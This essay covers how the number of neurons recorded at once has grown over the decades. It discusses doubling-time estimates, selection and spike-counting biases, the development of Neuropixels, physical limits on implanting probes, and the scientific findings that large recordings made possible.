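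### Record-setting studies and ordinary laboratories

The curve describes the best recordings of each period, and ordinary laboratories have usually been far below it. The Scientist's *New and Old Techniques in Modern Neuroscience* reports that recording two cells at once was normal in 1988, and György Buzsáki says his recording from 16 sites was the largest made in a rat up to then. Extending the 7.4-year curve back from 250 neurons in 2011 gives about 29 for 1988, so a laboratory that recorded two was nearly four doublings, or almost 30 years, behind.

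In 2017 the curve had reached about 440 neurons, but a typical rodent recording outside the hippocampus still yielded a few tens at most. A laboratory that replaced wires yielding 25 neurons with one Neuropixels probe yielding 225 would have gained more than three doublings at once. For most neuroscientists, progress has probably looked more like a few large jumps than steady growth of 10% a year.

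Selecting near-record studies also affects the slope. Under the rule about ten earlier papers, the neuron count needed for inclusion can only rise. Suppose electrodes never improve, but luck and skill vary so much that one study in ten records at least four times the typical number of neurons and one in a thousand records at least 30 times the typical number. The tenth-highest count would be about four times the typical one after 100 studies and about 30 times after 10,000. The count needed for inclusion would have risen more than sevenfold just because more people had run experiments.

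Selection cannot explain most of the growth. The largest counts have risen more than a thousandfold since the 1950s, and equipment has gone from one wire to thousands of channels. But a sevenfold rise is nearly three of the roughly eleven doublings since then, so recording technology may have improved somewhat more slowly than the curve rose.

The way researchers found the studies changed too. Stevenson's website invites readers to send in missing recordings, and people are more likely to remember and submit a very large one. In the 2024 survey, GPT-4o searched systematically for large datasets, but only among papers on bioRxiv, which opened in 2013. The survey relied on the older lists for earlier years. If the new search was more thorough, it would have found more of the very large recordings from recent years, which would have made the line steeper.

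The most recent data also depend heavily on one product. Nine of the ten largest electrode recordings in the 2024 survey used Neuropixels probes with several shanks. Groups that use the same probe will get similar counts, so ten such papers provide much less evidence about the pace of invention than ten independent results would.

### Changes in counting standards

Stevenson's list and the 2024 survey depend on the neuron counts each paper reports, but papers do not all count neurons the same way. Meshulam and Bialek caution that recording from a given number of neurons has come to mean different things, so a plot of the largest numbers leaves out a lot. Urai and colleagues call the lack of agreement on spike sorting a major challenge.

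The Allen Institute's six-probe session yielded about 760 units per probe before quality checks, while the institute's average after checks is about 225. The first figure is 3.4 times the second, or nearly 1.8 doublings. With a doubling time of 7.4 years, switching from counting units after checks to counting them before would look like 13 years of progress.

Counting errors would bias the estimated doubling time only if counting standards changed over the years. If every paper since 1950 had reported twice its true count, the fitted line would be higher but its slope would be the same. The 2024 fit covers about 34 years, or about 6.5 doublings. If 1.8 of those came from looser counting, the remaining 4.7 would imply a doubling time of about 7 years, close to the original estimate. If standards became stricter instead, the true doubling time was shorter than 5.2 years.

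There is evidence that the way neurons are counted has drifted in both directions. Some early studies counted a mixture of several cells as one neuron, while modern sorters sometimes split one neuron into two units. Sorters have also become better at finding real neurons. Kilosort4 finds about 20% more than its predecessor, which equals about two years of growth at a doubling time of 7.4 years.

Mistaking a pooled total for a simultaneous count would be a much larger error. Urai and colleagues cite a Neuropixels study of about 30,000 neurons in mice, a total that combines many sessions. A curve that starts at 250 neurons in 2011 and doubles every 7.4 years would not reach 30,000 until about 2062. This mistake is easy to make. For example, the instructions that Mineault and colleagues gave GPT-4o include a sample sentence about recording 10,000 neurons across five mice, and a reader can't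 tell from that sentence alone how many came from any one mouse. The instructions did ask for the number recorded at once in each session, and Mineault's check by hand should have caught the worst mistakes.

### Steady growth or acceleration

The early part of the curve is based on a few very small neuron counts. A line from 1 neuron in 1955 to 250 in 2011 has a doubling time of 7.0 years. Starting from 2 neurons instead gives 8.0 years, a difference larger than the stated uncertainty of 0.4 years. A fit to 56 studies is less sensitive than this two-point example, but the early studies still have a lot of influence because they are few and lie at one end of the line.

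The doubling time also depends on the starting date. A line from 2 neurons in 1929, the date of Krüger's earliest example, to 250 in 2011 would have a doubling time of nearly 12 years. Stevenson's list starts around 1950, which is sensible because people were hardly trying to record many cells before then, but it makes the growth look faster and steadier than a longer history would.

Researchers disagree about whether growth has sped up since. Meshulam and Bialek find that growth over the past decade kept about the same pace as in the previous five decades. The accelerating curve on xcorr fits the data better than a straight line, but it is also more flexible, and the Poisson model pulls it towards the largest recent counts. The 2024 fit offers some support for acceleration, because its doubling time of 5.2 years after 1990 is shorter than the 7.4 years for the whole period up to 2011. However,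 the two estimates differ in how researchers found the papers as well as in the period covered.

The counts have probably doubled about every five or six years since 1990, somewhat faster than Stevenson and Kording first estimated. Growth may still be accelerating, but that is much less certain, because a single jump, such as the arrival of Neuropixels in 2017, can make the end of a curve bend upward even if the long-run pace has not changed.

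Later recordings should help to show which doubling time is right. Mineault and colleagues predict that recordings of 10,000 neurons with electrodes will be commonplace in 2035. At 5.2 years per doubling, that implies about 2,300 neurons in 2024. Starting from that number, a doubling time of 7.4 years would give about 6,400 neurons in 2035, and 3.6 years would give about 19,000. Testing these predictions will take many recordings, because even the counts from Wilson and McNaughton's three rats differed by a factor of two.

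## Why the growth was steady, and what physically limits it

The number of neurons recorded at once doubled every seven years or so without anyone planning it. The pattern had lasted for decades before Stevenson and Kording measured it in 2011, and whether it continues depends on what caused it. If the progress came mostly from the chip industry, the growth might last as long as chips keep improving. If it came from a few good inventions, it could stall until somebody has the next one. Recording also has physical limits, because electrodes displace brain tissue and electronics heat it.

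### Progress borrowed from the chip industry

Aimone (2017) writes in *Exponential scaling of neural algorithms* that miniaturisation under Moore's law largely drove the advances that let neuroscientists measure thousands of neurons at a time. This is clearly true of Neuropixels probes. Open Ephys, which develops open-source recording tools, points out that only the manufacturing process used for phone and camera chips can pack their recording sites so densely.

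The explanation works much less well for earlier decades. *Trend Investigation of Biopotential Recording Front-End Channels for Invasive and Non-Invasive Applications* (Lee and Je, 2023) surveyed more than 350 designs for chips that amplify signals from the body. Until the end of the 1990s, none had more than 20 channels. By then Wilson and McNaughton had recorded 148 neurons in one rat with tetrodes they made by hand. Specialised recording chips therefore cannot explain the first hundredfold increase, though cheaper computers surely helped store and sort the signals.

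Neuron counts have also grown far more slowly than transistor counts. Lee and Je explain that recording chips gain less from miniaturisation than processors do because small transistors are noisier. A recording amplifier has to add very little noise to a signal of perhaps 100 microvolts, whereas a digital circuit only has to distinguish a one from a zero, so its transistors can shrink much further. Many designers of recording chips have therefore stayed with an old process, with features no smaller than 180 nanometres, that processor makers left long ago.

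Chips can record on many more channels when they don't have to be inserted into a brain. In *A very large-scale microelectrode array for cellular-resolution electrophysiology*, researchers laid a piece of mouse retina on a chip and picked up spikes on 34,187 electrodes at once. The number of neurons was smaller, because neighbouring electrodes often picked up the same cell. The electrode count is still about eleven times the number of channels that Chang and colleagues read from two Quad Base probes in a living mouse. Engineers can evidently make tens of thousands of channels, so the harder problem is getting them into the tissue.

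### One technology after another

Aimone also describes how Moore's law continued through many changes of method, because whenever one material or process reached its limit, another could take over. Something similar happened with electrodes. When tetrode counts levelled off after 1993, microwires in monkeys reached higher counts, and then Neuropixels overtook both.

This explains why the growth continued, but not why it was steady, since a new method won't necessarily arrive just as the old one levels off. The pace varied a great deal between the recordings described so far.

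| Period | Neurons at start and end | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1970s to 1993 | 2 to 148 | about 2.3 |
| 1993 to 2003 | 148 to 247 | 13.5 |
| 2003 to 2014 | 247 to 494 | 11 |
| 2014 to 2017 | 494 to 741 | 5.1 |

The recordings in the table come from different animals and were not necessarily the largest of their time. A fuller list would probably show smaller swings, but the growth shown here looks more like bursts and pauses than a fixed rate.

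Newer methods also built on older ones. *Technological Parasitism* (2019) argues against models in which new products only replace old ones, because technologies also advance by interacting with each other. For example, spike sorters for silicon probes still rely on the principle behind the tetrode.

### Relieving one bottleneck at a time

Each new method removed a different obstacle. Tetrodes made it easier to tell cells apart, silicon probes removed the need for a separate shaft for each recording site, and Neuropixels moved the amplifiers onto the probe. The next obstacle was analysis. In the abstract of a talk at Stanford University, Timothy Harris, who led the development of Neuropixels, says the volume of data has made spike sorting a bottleneck and that different sorters often disagree alarmingly.

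*The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) presents a mathematical model of how such bottlenecks affect progress. In the model, a technology consists of components that each have a cost, and changing one component also changes the costs of d − 1 others. Each attempt at innovation picks a component at random, draws new costs for it and the components it affects, and keeps the change only if their combined cost falls.

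Suppose first that there is a single component, with a cost c between 0 and 1, and that every new cost in that range is equally likely. The chance that a new draw is an improvement is then c, and an improvement halves the cost on average. As the cost falls, improvements become rarer, so each halving takes about twice as many attempts as the one before. When d components have to improve together, a lucky draw is rarer still. After many attempts, t, the cost follows

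c ∝ t^(−1/(γd))

where γ measures how hard it is to improve a single component. With γ = 1 and d = 1, halving the cost requires doubling the total number of attempts. With d = 3, it requires eight times as many.

The parts of a neural probe are closely connected in this sense. Adding metal lines can widen the shank, which displaces more tissue, and shrinking the amplifiers makes them noisier. If we treat a doubling of the neuron count as a halving of the cost per neuron, then with d = 3 and a doubling time of 7.4 years, the total number of attempts would have to grow by 32% a year, or more than a millionfold over 50 years. With d = 1, it would have to grow only about 110-fold over the same period.

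Nobody has counted the attempts to improve probes, but a few hundred laboratories can't have made a million times as many as their predecessors. Either probes are easier to improve than we would expect from how connected their parts are, or their designers benefited from a huge number of attempts by other people. The second explanation seems more likely for the silicon era, because the chip industry had already spent decades refining the manufacturing process.

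In the model, progress is also smoother when several components are equally hard to improve, because their ups and downs average out and the total cost falls steadily. If one component is much harder to improve than the rest, it comes to dominate the cost, and long pauses alternate with sudden drops. The years when wiring limited the neuron count, followed by the arrival of Neuropixels, look more like the second case.

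*Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) criticises the random trial-and-error model and similar ones for ignoring the exchange between science and technology. Michigan's silicon probes, for example, depended on the discovery that silicon rich in boron resists etching, which Wise's team did not have to find by chance while making electrodes.

### How Neuropixels came about

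Neuron counts are easy to compare between laboratories, which makes them an attractive target for funders. Aimone notes that the US BRAIN Initiative, a large public research programme, aims to record a million neurons at once in awake animals. A shared target may have helped in recent years, but it can't explain the growth before 2011, because nobody had plotted the curve by then. DARPA's earlier attempt to reach a million neurons did not succeed.

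Neuropixels is a better test of what deliberate engineering can do. StatNano (2022) reprints a first-hand account of a 2010 meeting at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, where neuroscientists discussed using advanced microelectronics to build a new sensor. Harris, who worked at the institute, told the meeting that they needed to record every spike from every neuron in a local circuit of a freely moving animal.

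Three years later, according to the Simons Foundation's *A New Era in Neural Recording*, Harris persuaded four non-profit organisations to provide $5.5 million in grants: the Janelia Research Campus, the Allen Institute, the Gatsby Foundation and the Wellcome Trust. Earlier silicon probes had mostly come from university workshops with older equipment, because large commercial chip factories had little interest in small orders from neuroscientists. Harris enlisted imec, which had commercial-grade production and support from the Flemish government.

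Imec's contributions included knowledge of materials that a university group might not have had. In the interview *Navigating neurophotonics, words of wisdom*, the physicist David Kleinfeld credits an unnamed imec employee with coating the recording sites in titanium nitride, a material that toughens drill bits. The coating's tiny crystals give each site a much larger surface area, which lowers the noise. Platinum black, an older coating with a similar purpose, tends to flake off.

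The developers also chose not to license the probe to a commercial vendor, which kept the price to about $1,400 but left buyers without the usual customer support. Harris worried that the arrangement might collapse, but users helped one another, partly through an online group of about 750 people. By July 2021, imec had shipped thousands of probes to more than 450 laboratories.

That is roughly $12,000 of the original grants per laboratory, and less than $4 per channel. The early 128-channel system that Buzsáki described cost nearly $2,000 per channel, though the Neuropixels figure leaves out the equipment the probe plugs into. A single laboratory could hardly have justified spending $5.5 million on its own probe, but the cost was modest once hundreds of laboratories used it.

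The BRAIN Initiative has since provided $13.5 million for a successor that can read about 2,000 channels in a package the size of a 2.0 probe. Harris expected prototypes in 2024 and commercial versions in 2025. Chang and colleagues and Yang and colleagues have each described a 1,536-channel probe, which comes close to that capacity, but Chang's has a much larger base and Yang's had not yet recorded from a brain.

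### What the curve might look like without it

Without Neuropixels, the curve would lose most of its highest points, but other projects were also making progress. The number of neurons recorded with microwires in monkeys doubled between 2003 and 2014, and at that pace would reach about 1,050 by 2026. This is only a rough estimate because it extrapolates from two recordings by one research group.

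Flexible probes support a similar conclusion. *Capturing the Electrical Activity of all Cortical Neurons* (Kaszás, Meszéna and colleagues, 2025) lists a flexible device with 1,024 sites that recorded up to 1,355 units at once. So even without Neuropixels, the largest recordings might have reached the 1,000 or so neurons that Stevenson and Kording forecast for 2026, though they would probably have fallen one or two doublings short of the several thousand that researchers can actually record.

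Ordinary laboratories would have lost more without the concentrated effort. Few of them could have built a 1,792-wire implant or a custom array of flexible threads, and many would still be recording a few dozen neurons at a time. The effort probably did more to spread large recordings to other laboratories than to raise the record number of neurons, and it came too late to explain most of the curve.

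### Why imaging grew faster

Calcium imaging has doubled its neuron counts about every two years or less, and one possible reason is that it had richer industries to borrow technology from. Dean, Ahanonu and colleagues (2013), in *On the Technology Prospects and Investment Opportunities for Scalable Neuroscience*, write that most imaging technologies developed largely independently of neuroscience. Health care, materials science and chip manufacturing pay to improve them. Microscopes that film neurons with a camera also benefit from image sensors improved for phones and consumer cameras.

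The largest recordings don't rely on consumer sensors, so those sensors can't fully explain the steady growth. *Multiregion neuronal activity* reports that light beads microscopy, which scans the brain with a laser, might record up to a million neurons about twice a second. Recording another neuron this way takes a little more scanning time rather than another wire through the brain.

Researchers can record more neurons by measuring each one less often. Measuring a million neurons twice a second takes two million readings a second. Catching every spike takes about 1,000 readings a second per neuron, so the same two million would cover only 2,000 neurons, which is within the range of the largest electrode recordings. The comparison is crude, since calcium signals are too slow to show every spike at any imaging rate, but it suggests that some of imaging's faster growth came from accepting slower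 measurements.

Faster imaging also needs more light, and light heats the brain. In *Physical Principles for Scalable Neural Recording*, Adam Marblestone and colleagues calculate the minimum laser power for two-photon microscopy, a common method that uses very short laser pulses. Giving each of 100 million neurons a pulse of 0.1 billionths of a joule 1,000 times a second would take 10 watts. The researchers estimate that a mouse brain can absorb about 0.04 watts before it warms by 2°C. Brighter indicator molecules would help. Neuroscience News describes a newer system, FlatMux, that captures millisecond voltage changes in larger groups of neurons and should record still larger groups as indicators improve, without more laser power.

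### How smooth the trend really was

Some of the steadiness comes from how researchers draw the curve. On a logarithmic chart that runs from 1 to 10,000 neurons, a twofold error moves a point by less than 8% of the chart's height. A ten-year pause therefore looks like a small dip. Leaving out ordinary experiments also makes the curve look smoother.

Long exponential trends are common in other technologies, however. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested how well past cost trends for 53 technologies would have predicted their later costs. The price of solar panels fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013, and since 1980 it has fallen by roughly 10% a year. By Stevenson and Kording's estimate, the number of neurons recorded at once grew by about the same percentage each year. But coal prices show no long-term trend over 150 years, and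 nuclear electricity became two or three times as expensive.

Trends sometimes broke, but Farmer and Lafond found that the trends were consistent enough to make useful forecasts without knowing what drove each technology. This is encouraging for the neuron curve, although people are more likely to keep long price records for products that succeed.

Farmer and Lafond also show how uncertain such forecasts are. They treat the logarithm of a cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

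y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here μ is the average yearly change and n(t) is a random shock. A straight-line fit treats each deviation from the line as temporary. In a random walk, a good or bad year permanently shifts everything that comes after it. If the shocks are independent and have standard deviation K, a forecast τ years ahead, based on m years of data, has an error with variance

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

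The first term comes from new shocks and the second from misjudging the average change.

If the neuron count had typical yearly shocks of 15% (a figure chosen only for illustration), a forecast 15 years ahead based on 50 years of data would typically be off by a factor of about 1.9. The forecast of 1,020 neurons for 2026 should then have come with a range of roughly 530 to 2,000. Chang and colleagues' average of 1,139 was much closer to the forecast than this typical error, so the match was partly luck.

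Past data also can't show whether time or effort drives a trend. Forecasters can assume that costs fall with time or that they fall with cumulative production. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) finds that the two methods usually err in the same direction and by similar amounts, though forecasts based on production are slightly more accurate. If the number of people building probes stopped growing, growth in the neuron count could slow, even though its past growth fits a simple function of time.

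The best-supported of these explanations is that new methods removed one bottleneck after another, increasingly with help from other industries. The process was uneven, though it looks smoother on the logarithmic chart.

### How many sites a whole brain would need

Marblestone and colleagues also work out what recording every neuron in a mouse brain with electrodes would take. They start with how far away a site can pick up a spike. Close to a neuron, the signal falls by a factor of about 2.7 every 28 micrometres, so the greatest usable distance is

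r = 28 micrometres × ln(S)

where S is the size of the largest spikes divided by the noise. With S = 100, r is about 130 micrometres. An electrode with ten times less noise would reach only about 190, so better amplifiers can't extend the range very far.

If sites 130 micrometres from a neuron were good enough, about 130,000 of them could cover the whole brain. But each would pick up some 800 neurons, and software would have to separate them. Marblestone and colleagues use a formula from information theory to show why this is close to impossible. It gives the maximum number of bits per second that a noisy channel can carry:

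C = B × log2(1 + S/N)

B is the range of frequencies the channel can carry, here 10,000 cycles per second, and S/N is the signal's power divided by the noise's power. For the 400 neurons farther away, S/N is at most about 16, so the channel can carry at most roughly 40,000 bits per second. Reporting whether each of those neurons fired in every millisecond takes 400,000 bits per second. Ideal compression would reduce this to about 20,000, because neurons are silent most of the time, but real spikes look too much alike for compression to come close to that ideal.

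A more realistic figure at the time was ten neurons per site, which would require 7.5 million sites to record the whole brain. About 19,500 standard Neuropixels probes would provide that many channels.

Heat would be a serious problem if every site had its own amplifier inside the brain. Raducanu and colleagues allowed about 3.3 microwatts per site. At that rate, 7.5 million sites would use 25 watts, roughly 600 times what a mouse brain can tolerate. Keeping the amplifiers outside the brain avoids most of this heat, but every site then needs its own line to the surface unless engineers find another way to share lines.

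Getting the data out is easier, at least by cable. At one bit per neuron per millisecond, the 75 million neurons that Marblestone and colleagues assume would produce 75 billion bits per second. Storing the raw voltages from 7.5 million sites, at Neuropixels' sampling rate and precision, would take about a million gigabytes an hour. Optical fibres can carry data that fast, though few laboratories could afford to keep it for long. Sending it by radio from inside the brain would use far too much power.

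### Covering a mouse cortex

The amount of brain tissue that probes displace may be the hardest limit on recording. Marblestone and colleagues assume that probes can take up 1% of the brain's volume without disrupting it, but they call this a first guess. The large wire implants they cite displaced less than 0.1%.

Kaszás and colleagues apply the 1% limit to a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, which contains about 92,000 neurons. Their tolerant scenario assumes that software can separate 100 neurons per site, while their strict scenario assumes only three and needs the sites to be much closer together. Even three is generous, because the devices they review all averaged fewer than two units per site.

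Their figures imply that the whole cortex contains about 9.2 million neurons, assuming it has a volume of 100 cubic millimetres (about a quarter of the brain) and is 1.2 millimetres thick. Its surface area would then be about 83 square millimetres.

| | Tolerant scenario | Strict scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons separated per site | 100 | 3 |
| Sites for the whole cortex | 92,000 | 3.1 million |
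| Shanks per square millimetre | 59 | 608 |
| Shanks for the whole cortex | 4,900 | 51,000 |
| Widest shank within the 1% limit | 14.7 micrometres | 4.6 micrometres |
| Share of the cortex that Neuropixels shanks would fill | 8% | 85% |

At 70 micrometres wide, Neuropixels shanks are too big for either scenario. Within the 1% limit, about 600 of them would fit in the whole cortex. Each would have about 120 sites within the 1.2 millimetres of tissue. At the first version's average yield of 0.64 neurons per site, together they would record about 46,000 neurons, or half a percent of those in the cortex.

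It is also about 40 times Chang and colleagues' average, or a little over five doublings. At 5.2 years per doubling, growth could continue for nearly 28 years before shanks of this size reached the limit in a mouse's cortex. In his Stanford abstract, Harris considered the prospects for a similar increase in capacity, a further 10- to 50-fold. Practical problems would come first, such as finding room above a mouse's head for the bases of hundreds of probes.

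Going much further would require thinner shanks. Kleinfeld, Luan and colleagues argue in *Can One Concurrently Record Electrical Spikes from Every Neuron in a Mammalian Brain?* (2019) that stiff electrodes could in principle record from essentially every neuron in the cortex. UC San Diego's *Wired to Think* describes their proposed probe as a very thin diamond needle under layers of wiring, insulation and recording sites. Kleinfeld and colleagues acknowledge that such needles need unusual materials and manufacturing methods, and that heat from the electronics is still a challenge.

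Kaszás and colleagues are more pessimistic, because they think the physics of inserting electrodes fundamentally limits how densely researchers can pack them. The force a needle can withstand before it buckles is proportional to the fourth power of its radius, so halving the radius reduces that force 16-fold. Diamond is stiffer than tungsten or silicon, but the extra stiffness makes up for only a small part of the loss.

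Tissue damage is the other point of disagreement. Kaszás and colleagues define a device's "butcher number" as the number of neurons it destroys divided by the number it records. Recording nearly every neuron would require a value below about 0.05. They estimate 4.6 for a Neuropixels probe in an animal, or about 930 neurons destroyed for 200 recorded, and close to 300 for the Utah arrays they review in people. These estimates are based on the size of each device, not counts of dead cells, and may be too high if some neurons move aside.

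Kaszás and colleagues add that most neurons within 100 micrometres of a rigid shank can die over the following months. If that always happened, the strict scenario's shanks, 41 micrometres apart, would kill most of the neurons they were meant to record. The loss can't always be so severe, since Jun and colleagues still recorded more than 100 neurons from a mouse over 150 days, using sites that detect neurons only within about 100 micrometres. But nobody has packed shanks nearly that densely, and the damage from each may add up.

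### What flexible probes change

A flexible probe moves with the brain instead of cutting into it, so it causes less scarring and can last longer. Kleinfeld and colleagues consider better flexible materials essential for recording from the brainstem and spinal cord of moving animals. Thin probes of stiff material can also bend. Carbon fibres 4 to 8 micrometres thick are close to the width that the strict scenario requires, and they cause relatively little scarring. However, the designs that Kaszás and colleagues review have only one recording site per fibre.

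A thread soft enough to bend with the tissue also bends when someone tries to push it in. Researchers usually attach it to a stiff needle, called a shuttle, and pull the needle out afterwards. The shuttle makes its own hole, so the damage during surgery depends on its width as well as the thread's. The flexible device that recorded 1,355 units has an estimated butcher number of 2.3, about half that of the Neuropixels probe but still nearly 50 times the target.

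Each thread or small group of threads also needs its own insertion. A surgical robot that places six threads a minute would take almost six days, working nonstop, to insert the 51,000 threads the strict scenario requires, and it would have to avoid blood vessels every time. Marblestone and colleagues suggest threading extremely fine wires through the vessels instead, since these reach every part of the brain. But the narrowest capillaries are only 3 to 4 micrometres wide, and blocking too many would cause a stroke.

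## What recording more neurons did for understanding

Stevenson and Kording also examined which methods of analysis benefit from recording more neurons. The traditional method measures each neuron's tuning curve, which shows how its firing rate depends on something outside the brain, such as the angle of a line or the direction of a reach. One neuron's tuning curve becomes no more accurate when the experimenter also records 500 others. Other models predict a neuron's spikes from the activity of the neurons around it. Stevenson and Kording found that these models improved with larger recordings, but roughly with the logarithm of the number of neurons, so going from 100 neurons to 200 helped about as much as going from 10 to 20.

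If that relationship held, exponential growth in the number of neurons recorded would improve prediction accuracy only linearly. At their doubling time, accuracy would rise by the same amount every 7.4 years.

### Why each extra neuron adds less

In *Functional Connectivity and Tuning Curves in Populations of Simultaneously Recorded Neurons*, Stevenson, London and colleagues predicted each neuron's spike counts from external variables alone (its tuning curve), from the other recorded neurons alone, and from both. They used ten recordings of 31 to 107 neurons each, from six brain areas and four species. In most of the recordings, the other neurons gave better predictions than the tuning curve once the model included 10 to 30 of them.

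This is surprising, because a neuron receives input from tens of thousands of others, and the recorded ones were probably not connected to it. The explanation is probably that many neurons share input. If a monkey becomes more alert and a whole patch of cortex fires faster, the change can be detected from any few neurons in the patch. A tuning curve misses it because the stimulus has stayed the same. The advantage over tuning curves disappeared when the team shuffled each neuron's counts among trials with the same stimulus or target, which removes this shared variation but keeps the tuning.

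Shared input also explains why the gains shrink. The first few neurons reveal most of what the population has in common, and later ones largely repeat it. In the team's simulations, accuracy was approximately proportional to

n / (1 + ρpn)

where n is the number of recorded neurons, ρ is the correlation between them and p is the fraction that are relevant to the neuron being predicted. Accuracy reaches half of its ceiling when n = 1/(ρp). The table shows how close it comes to the ceiling if every recorded neuron is relevant.

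| Correlation between neurons | 10 neurons | 100 neurons | 1,000 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 71% | 96% | 99.6% |
| 0.05 | 33% | 83% | 98% |
| 0.01 | 9% | 50% | 91% |

In its middle range, this curve looks much like a logarithm. Tripling the number of neurons can raise accuracy from 25% to 50% of the ceiling, and a second tripling raises it to 75%. The next two triplings add only 15 and 6 percentage points. This curve levels off while a logarithm keeps rising, but researchers could hardly tell the two apart from recordings of a hundred neurons.

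The hippocampus was an exception. Its neurons were only weakly correlated, and accuracy was still rising almost in proportion to the number of neurons at the recordings' limits of 76 and 87. Sparse connections could produce the same pattern, so the data do not show which explanation is right.

Larger models also need more data. With ten times as many neurons, there are about a hundred times as many possible influences between them to estimate, but an animal will not perform a task for ten or a hundred times as long.

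Some gains have nevertheless continued far beyond a hundred neurons. *Analysis methods for large-scale neuronal recordings*, by Stringer and Pachitariu, describes a model that predicts activity in the upper layers of mouse cortex from the movements of the animal's face. The model accounts for about 55% of the variance that such a model could explain. It kept improving as more neurons were recorded at once, up to about 10,000, because a larger recording can support a model with more parameters.

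Recording more neurons also makes it easier to decode a stimulus, meaning to work out from the activity what the animal saw. In some sensory areas, the decoding error approaches zero as researchers add neurons. This counts against theories in which noise in the cortex limits what an animal can perceive, since shared noise should keep the error above zero however many neurons are averaged. The test requires simultaneous recording, because pooling neurons from different days removes the noise they share and makes decoding look better than it is. Stevenson and colleagues estimated that decoding would have been about 25% more accurate if the neurons had kept their tuning but varied independently.

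However, researchers can decode brain activity accurately and still learn little about how the brain works. Stringer and Pachitariu expect that with enough neurons, researchers may be able to decode any variable they are interested in. Decoding a variable from a brain area would then be weaker evidence that the area uses it.

### Surveys of the whole brain

Large recordings have been most obviously useful for finding where in the brain a signal occurs. In *Distributed coding of choice, action and engagement across the mouse brain* (2019), Nicholas Steinmetz and colleagues used Neuropixels probes to record about 30,000 neurons, pooled over many sessions, in mice that reported where a visual pattern appeared. The main result, as Urai and colleagues describe it, was that neurons whose activity reflected the mouse's choice were sparse but widely scattered, and plentiful in deep structures that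 researchers on decision-making had overlooked, such as the midbrain reticular nucleus.

The same study found that only about 18% of neurons in the primary visual cortex responded to the striped patterns it used. Single-electrode experimenters had usually searched for cells that responded well, so they could not measure this share. The figure depends on the stimuli, though. Another Neuropixels study showed mice a wider variety of images and found receptive fields in up to 70% of the neurons. The figure also depends on the method, because spike sorting favours cells that fire often. A calcium imaging survey of about 60,000 neurons used the same images as the second study and found many cells that responded to none of them.

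The International Brain Laboratory later made a much larger survey. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) reports that 12 laboratories trained 139 mice on the same task. A visual stimulus appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse had to turn a wheel to bring it to the centre. The laboratories inserted 699 Neuropixels probes, covering 279 brain areas.

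The paper's abstract reports 621,733 neurons, but this total includes units that mix several cells. Only 75,708, or 12%, passed the quality checks, an average of 108 per probe. Most recordings used two probes, so a typical simultaneous count was a little over 200. That is not far above the 148 neurons that Wilson and McNaughton recorded in their best rat in 1993.

The survey still showed things that a small sample would have missed. When Meshulam and colleagues held the mouse's choice and other variables constant, only 0.5% of neurons distinguished a stimulus on the left from one on the right in the first tenth of a second after it appeared. A laboratory recording 100 neurons at random across the brain would have had about a 40% chance of finding even one of these. Even in the visual cortex, the share reached only about 10%, perhaps because many neurons there had receptive fields elsewhere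 on the screen.

Meshulam and colleagues could also follow the signal through the brain. It appeared in the visual thalamus after about 34 milliseconds, in the primary visual cortex after 42, and in parts of the midbrain and hindbrain after 100 to 120. Activity related to the coming movement occurred almost everywhere, and responses to the reward were widespread.

Nearly all of this required a lot of data but not simultaneous recording. To measure the timing, for example, the team averaged each neuron's activity over trials and combined neurons from different mice as if they came from one session. Only a smaller analysis of how well activity in one area predicted later activity in another needed neurons recorded together.

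In *Brain-wide dynamics linking sensation to action during decision-making*, Khilkevich, Lohse and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion about how animals weigh evidence. They recorded across the brains of mice that had learned to report changes in an ambiguous image. After training, small groups of neurons in most brain areas accumulated the evidence and drove activity that prepared the movement. Earlier studies had generally looked for such neurons in a few areas chosen in advance, so they could not show how common these neurons were elsewhere.

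A map of where signals occur does not show which areas the animal needs. Meshulam and colleagues point out that experimenters have sometimes silenced an area with strong decision signals and seen little change in behaviour. However many neurons are recorded, finding out which areas are needed takes an experiment that interferes with the brain.

### Movement signals

Large recordings also revealed that small movements affect activity across much of the brain. In separate 2019 studies, Carsen Stringer and colleagues and Simon Musall and colleagues filmed mice while recording their neurons. They used software to find patterns of movement in the video instead of choosing a few in advance. Neuroscientists already knew that running changes activity in the visual cortex. According to Urai and colleagues, these studies found that many other movements, including twitches of the face and hind legs,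 affect activity in many brain areas.

Although Musall's mice were experts at a decision task, their neural signals about movement were often larger than those about the task. Some of what neuroscientists had treated as random variation between trials was therefore related to fidgeting. The result also complicates the study of decisions, because activity that ramps up before a choice may reflect a mixture of stimuli and movements. Models that include both can separate their effects if the animal's movements vary enough from trial to trial. Stringer and Pachitariu write that movement signals are much more widespread than decision signals when the two are separated this way.

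Researchers with a good camera could have discovered movement signals by recording one neuron at a time, so this finding owes as much to better video analysis as to better electrodes. But they needed simultaneous recording to discover that, in the mouse visual cortex, the patterns of activity that images evoke are almost perpendicular to the spontaneous patterns that accompany facial movements. Spontaneous patterns do not repeat on cue, so nobody could assemble them from neurons recorded on different days. Because the two sets of patterns are almost perpendicular, other brain areas could in principle read information about the image with little interference from movement.

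Urai and colleagues list other findings that depend on recording neurons together. When a rat rests, its place cells can fire in the order of a route it has run, forwards or backwards. Each replay is so brief that researchers need to know when many cells fire relative to one another, to within tens of milliseconds. In monkeys, a slow drift in activity shared between visual and prefrontal cortex predicted how impulsive the animal would be over a session. The drift raised the firing of some neurons and lowered that of others, so simply averaging their activity would have hidden it.

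Researchers recorded about 150 neurons in the isolated nervous system of a leech and found a combination of them that predicted, earlier than any single neuron, whether the nervous system would produce swimming or crawling. They then stimulated one cell that contributed strongly to the combination, which made crawling more likely. Recording many neurons at once led directly to a test of cause and effect here, though the experiment covered far fewer neurons than the mouse surveys.

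### How many independent patterns a population has

Recording more neurons helps more if they do different things. If two neurons always rise and fall together, a plot of one firing rate against the other is a straight line, and a single number describes both. Neuroscientists call the number of independent patterns in a population its dimensionality. They usually estimate it with principal component analysis, which finds the pattern that accounts for the most variance, then the pattern that accounts for the most of what remains, and so on. If the variances of these patterns are λ1, λ2 and so on, a common measure of dimensionality is

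D = (λ1 + λ2 + …)² / (λ1² + λ2² + …)

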